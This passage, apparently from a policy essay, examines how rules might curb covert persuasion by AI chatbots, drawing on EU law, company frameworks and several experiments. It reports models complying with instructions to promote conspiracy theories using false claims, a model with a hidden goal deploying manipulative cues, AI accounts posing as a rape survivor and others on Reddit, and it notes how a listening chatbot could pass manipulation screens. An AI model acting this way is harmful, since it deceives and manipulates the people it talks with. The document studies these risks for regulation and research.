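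The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 but did not fill this gap. The law firm Abreu Advogados reports in *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026) that two new bans apply from 2 December. According to FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, they cover AI that generates child sexual abuse material or intimate images without consent.

The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, requires signatories that build the most capable models to assess four named risks, including harmful manipulation. The code highlights conversations with many turns and influence that people can't reasonably detect, both relevant to a listening chatbot. But it focuses on large populations and high-stakes decision-makers, not on every chatbot that steers a conversation.

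The companies have taken different approaches. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks tracked by its Preparedness Framework, saying it would rely instead on its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework that September, so that dangerous levels of the ability would trigger extra precautions. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, rules out techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses or bypass a person's rational agency. It also treats influence that Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing as a warning sign. Of the three approaches, Anthropic's comes closest to addressing a friendly conversation with a hidden purpose.

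### What an accuracy rule can stop

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence for requiring AI to be truthful. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI that argued for or against it. The first three experiments used GPT-4o. The table shows how belief changed, in points on a 100-point scale.

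| Version of GPT-4o | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| Standard, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |

Instructing the standard model to be accurate reduced its ability to promote conspiracy theories by about three-fifths and had little effect on its ability to debunk them. In 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote a theory, the model didn't do so, and it often argued against the theory as it set out the facts. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. In the other 85%, the model raised belief by about 7.6 points, which was 64% of its usual effect. The weighted average is 0.85 × 7.6 − 0.15 × 14.4, or a rise of about 4.3 points, close to the 4.6 observed.

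If the model had never changed sides, the effect would have fallen only from 11.9 to about 7.6, so changing sides accounts for roughly two-fifths of the rule's benefit. This estimate is rough because the model may have changed sides mainly on the weakest theories.

That part of the benefit may not carry over to politics. An automated fact-check judged 91% of the participants' theories false, so a model that looked for accurate evidence tended to find evidence against them. On college fees or a minimum wage, a model can find accurate evidence for either side, so looking for it need not lead the model to switch sides.

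Accurate claims can also mislead. In the quarter of truth-constrained conversations with the most accurate claims, belief in the conspiracy still rose by 5.1 points. Costello and colleagues suggest that the model selected facts that seemed to support the conspiracy and left out the context.

An accuracy rule would apply to even less of what a chatbot says when it listens, since Hackenburg's team found that models told to listen make far fewer factual claims than models told to inform. A question such as "What would have helped when you lost that job?" can't be false, and a fact-checker can't confirm whether a story about an unnamed roofer who drove his daughter to hospital is true. To cover stories, the rule would have to require either a documented source or a clear statement that the story is invented. Even then, a true story could make a rare case seem typical.

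Correcting people afterwards has the same limitation. After a second AI conversation rebutted the false claims, participants believed the theory less than they had at the start. But someone who warmed to refugees after imagining a border crossing may have heard no false claim to rebut.

The fourth experiment shows that a company's published principles are poor evidence of what its model will do when a campaign writes the instructions, so safeguards need to be tested in the models themselves. The researchers told four leading models of the time to promote conspiracy theories and allowed them to invent evidence. GPT-5.2 complied in only 21% of conversations and usually argued against the theory. Gemini 3 Pro complied in 88%, Grok 4 in 94% and Claude Opus 4.6 in 97%. Between 41% and 89% of the claims these three models made in support of the theories were false.

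### Looking for manipulative tactics

Another safeguard is to screen conversations for known tactics. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), Google DeepMind tested Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. The researchers looked for eight cues: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, disparaging outsiders, making people doubt their surroundings, making them doubt their own perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency.

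Participants discussed a public policy, an investment or a health supplement. In one group, the model had a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative cues. In another, it had a hidden goal but no such instructions, and was told not to deceive anyone. A comparison group read one-sided information cards.

On public policy, 30.3% of the model's replies contained at least one cue when it was told to use them, compared with 8.8% when it wasn't. Both versions were more persuasive than the cards, with no significant difference between the two, so removing the cues might do little to reduce political persuasion. On health, however, the version told to manipulate reversed more people's initial preferences than the other version did.

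A screen for manipulative cues can be worthwhile even if it doesn't make a chatbot less persuasive, because frightening someone or making them doubt their own perception is wrong in itself. But the eight cues don't include warmth, open questions or invented stories, so a listening chatbot with a hidden aim could easily pass the screen.

A broader list, by contrast, risks flagging support that isn't manipulative. *CogManip* (2026), a test of 15 manipulation strategies, includes gaining trust through excessive catering to the user. That criterion would catch flattery, but an automated judge that applied it too loosely might also flag a counsellor who affirms a client's effort to cut down on drinking.

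### Saying what the chatbot is trying to do

Chen and colleagues found that a chatbot was no less persuasive when it said it was an AI. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found the same with an EU-style label, and also tested what happens when people learn that the chatbot aims to persuade them. In their July 2026 experiment, 1,500 British adults each talked to GPT-5.6 Terra about one of 60 policies. The chatbot was given the information prompt from *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, which told it to persuade with facts and not to reveal that it was trying to persuade.

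| What participants saw | Shift towards the chatbot's position, 100-point scale |
|---|---|
| No label | 12.6 |
| A prominent label saying the content was AI-generated | 13.1 |
| The label plus the chatbot's aim and instructions | 6.3 |

The label made no detectable difference, and the experiment was large enough to rule out an effect of more than 3.7 points in either direction. One likely reason is that people already knew what the label disclosed. Among those who saw no label, at least 98% knew they had talked to an AI, and almost 30% falsely remembered seeing a label.

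Disclosing the chatbot's aim and instructions cut the attitude shift roughly in half. Participants who saw the disclosure argued back more, found the conversation more manipulative and rated the chatbot about five points colder, but they were not detectably angrier. They also wrote slightly more messages than people who didn't see it, so the effect wasn't smaller because they left early.

The disclosure quoted an instruction telling the chatbot to conceal its goal, which an honest campaign would not have to admit. Learning about the concealment may have put people off more than learning about the goal. This is more plausible because all three groups had already heard that the conversation was outreach from a campaign promoting the policy. In *Just the facts*, an AI still reduced belief in conspiracies when people knew it was trying to change their minds. A statement like "I work for this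 campaign and hope to persuade you" might therefore reduce the effect by less than half.

We can't tell from this experiment how disclosure would affect a listening chatbot. People who know the chatbot's aim may argue back more, though a chatbot that mainly asks questions gives them less to argue with. But friendly questions may lose much of their appeal once people see them as a technique. A trial could test this by randomising whether the chatbot is instructed to inform or to listen, and whether people are told its aim, its aim and method, or neither.

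Participants also had to send at least two messages before they could continue the survey. A voter who receives the same disclosure in a text message can ignore the message, so disclosure could reduce a campaign's total influence more than the experiment suggests. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also point out that a dishonest campaign could misstate its aim, and they recommend making disclosures binding and open to audit.

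Velez and colleagues found that arguments slipped into everyday chats barely moved opinion. Safeguards are therefore less urgent there than in long conversations about the issue itself, where an AI with a hidden aim has much more effect.

### Invented people on Reddit

Labelling AI can matter even when it doesn't make the AI less persuasive. Between late 2024 and early 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions. The comments came from accounts that passed as human. In some of them, the AI posed as people such as a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed the Black Lives Matter movement.

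The forum's members had not agreed to take part. Its moderators revealed the experiment in April 2025, Reddit threatened legal action, and the researchers decided not to publish their results.

The invented identities were a bigger problem than the hidden persuasive aim, because these members had come to the forum to have their opinions challenged. The identities gave the comments the authority of experiences that nobody had lived through. They could also lead a reader to reply with a painful experience of her own, believing that she was confiding in another survivor, which would wrong her even if her opinion never changed.

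An AI label would have prevented most of this deception, since few people would believe a comment that began "as a survivor" if they knew software had written it. That is a good reason to require labels, though a labeled chatbot could still invent a survivor and talk about her in the third person.

### One conversation in four versions

Suppose a campaign in an EU country wants asylum seekers to be allowed to work after three months instead of a year. Its chatbot tells a baker that it is an AI and asks what she thinks. She says people should wait their turn. It asks whether she has ever had to wait for permission to work, and she describes the winter she lived on her savings until the council approved her kitchen. "You had the ovens and weren't allowed to light them," it says. Then it tells her about Yusuf, an electrician who has spent eleven months in a hostel, fixing other residents' lamps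 to keep busy.

In two versions, the chatbot begins by naming the campaign and saying it hopes to change her mind. In the other two, it says only that it would like to hear her views. Yusuf is either a real man who agreed to let the campaign use his story or a made-up person the chatbot presents as real.

| Rule | Aim declared, story true | Aim declared, story invented | Aim hidden, story true | Aim hidden, story invented |
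|---|---|---|---|---|
| Say that it is an AI (Article 50) | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Avoid the eight manipulative cues | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Tell only true stories | Passes | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| Declare the aim | Passes | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Avoid manipulative or deceptive techniques (one condition of Article 5) | Passes | Doubtful | Doubtful | Probably fails |
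| Avoid everything banned by Article 5 | Passes | Probably passes | Probably passes | Probably passes |

Current rules barely distinguish between the four versions. The chatbot satisfies Article 50 in every version, and Article 5 probably doesn't apply because a changed opinion about work permits is not significant harm. If the same conversation led the baker to give her savings to a fraudster, the financial loss could bring the deceptive versions under Article 5's ban.

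The two rules that do distinguish between them protect her in different ways. If the chatbot declares its aim but invents Yusuf, she knows to be sceptical but still takes him as evidence of what happens to asylum seekers. If Yusuf is real but the chatbot hides its aim, she hears nothing false but doesn't know why it is telling her about him rather than, say, a local electrician who is short of work. To allow only the first version, a legislator would need both rules and a way to inspect the chatbot's instructions and the source of its stories.

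### Comparing AI influence with citizen deliberation

Regulators could also look at where people's opinions end up. Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *DeliberationBench*, compare the opinion changes that follow AI conversations with those that follow deliberative polls. In a deliberative poll, a random sample of citizens gives its views, reads balanced briefing materials, discusses the issues in small groups, questions competing experts and then gives its views again. The researchers treat the opinion changes after these polls as a standard for legitimate influence, which people can accept without first agreeing on which opinions are right.

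The researchers took 65 proposals from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023, on subjects such as taxes, energy, voting and chatbots. Then 4,088 Americans each talked with one of six AI models. Three-quarters discussed a set of the proposals and the rest discussed travel. For each proposal, the researchers compared the average change after the AI conversations with the average change in the poll.

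Proposals that had gained more support in the polls also tended to gain more after the AI conversations. The relationship was statistically significant for American political issues (*p* = 0.02) and for questions about chatbots (*p* = 0.01). It did not appear among people who had discussed travel, so chatbot use alone doesn't explain it.

On the political issues, the polls narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points on a ten-point scale, but the gap hardly changed after the AI conversations (+0.03). Hewitt and colleagues suggest sycophancy as a possible reason, though they didn't test it.

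This is mildly reassuring about ordinary chatbots, which had instructions to act as discussion partners rather than to persuade. But the comparison can't rule out manipulation by a campaign's chatbot, because it covers the direction of opinion change, not the method. If deliberation makes people more favourable to nuclear power, a chatbot that invents a grateful power-plant worker could match the poll as well as one that gives accurate costs. An honest chatbot might also move opinion in a different direction from a poll because it has newer information. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge both problems and advise against training models to match the polls.

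The experiment also provides little evidence about listening. Participants sent 6.6 messages on average and reported their views only before and right after the chat. The researchers left out immigration, the main subject of deep canvassing trials, because too much had changed since the last poll.

A test of listening-based influence would need enough turns for people to tell a story of their own, perhaps 15 or 20, and a follow-up survey three months later. The same chatbot should also argue for each proposal with some people and against it with others. If its influence depends on good reasons, it should usually move people further towards the side that deliberation favours. Costello and colleagues found this kind of difference with GPT-4o under the truth rule, which moved people much further away from a conspiracy theory than towards one, whereas standard GPT-4o moved belief about equally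 in both directions.

A listening chatbot that moved people equally far in either direction would be concerning, because its success would depend little on the merits of the case. The concern would be weaker for a question of values, where both sides may have good reasons. A study that randomised both the direction of persuasion and whether the chatbot declared its aim, and added a placebo conversation, would have five groups. About 8,000 people would need to answer the final survey for the study to detect differences of 0.10 SD between groups.

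### Help that people accept knowingly

Strict rules could also prevent conversations that people want. El-Sayed and colleagues note that many people willingly seek persuasion from coaches and weight-loss services. A ban on simulated rapport could stop an AI smoking counsellor from repeating a client's worries back to her, and a ban on emotional appeals could stop it from mentioning the grandson she wants to keep up with. Someone who knows he is uneasy around transgender people might choose a conversation meant to reduce his prejudice.

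The Commission's guidelines suggest that even an app that uses subliminal techniques to teach a language is not manipulative if it is open about what it does and users freely agree. But the ban can apply to a wellness chatbot that exploits users' vulnerabilities and pushes them into dangerous exercise, even if they signed up for advice and the provider meant well.

Requiring such services to declare their aim would interfere with them much less than banning warmth would. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite earlier advertising research in which disclosure made little difference when the persuasive intent was already obvious. A smoker who opens an app called a quitting coach already knows what it is for, so telling her again should do little to reduce its effect.

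Campaigns against prejudice would probably lose more by declaring their aim, because many of the people they want to reach haven't asked for help. If declaring the aim halved an effect of 0.12 SD, a chatbot would need about twice as many conversations to achieve the same total change. The extra computing would be cheap, but recruiting the extra people would not, and an openly persuasive invitation might attract fewer of them. Some worthwhile persuasion would be lost, but people would know who was trying to change their minds before they began to explain their views.
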